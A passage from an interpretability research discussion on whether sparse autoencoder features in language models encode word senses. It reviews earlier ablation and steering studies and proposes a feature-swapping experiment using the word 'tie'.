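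The results depended heavily on how the features were changed. Setting the SAE's main features for a part of speech to zero lowered accuracy by 68 percentage points for the target and by the same amount for the others. The experiment shows that SAE features can control such predictions selectively. But it changed features only in the last layer, just before the model produces its output, so it does not show that earlier layers use them to determine a word's meaning.

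*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to word meaning. It removed and strengthened groups of SAE features related to country facts, word translations and verb forms, and measured how next-token probabilities changed. None of these tasks involves distinguishing two senses of the same word.

An experiment on senses would face two complications. First, a feature might reliably detect the neckwear sense of "tie" and still have little influence on the next word. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly reflect the input from those that mainly affect the output. Second, a single sense may depend on several features. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour linked to it. Adding more of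 a feature worked better, but this can push the model's vectors outside their normal range.

One could avoid some of these problems by exchanging features between real sentences. For example, given a wedding report and a football report that both contain "tie", one could find the group of features that best separates the two senses in other labelled sentences, then give each "tie" the other's activations for that group. If the model uses these features, "jacket" should become more likely after the football report and "equaliser" after the wedding report. Exchanging the same number of other features would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the vectors. To check that the exchange hadn't changed the word form, one could ask the model to repeat the word, which should still be "tie".
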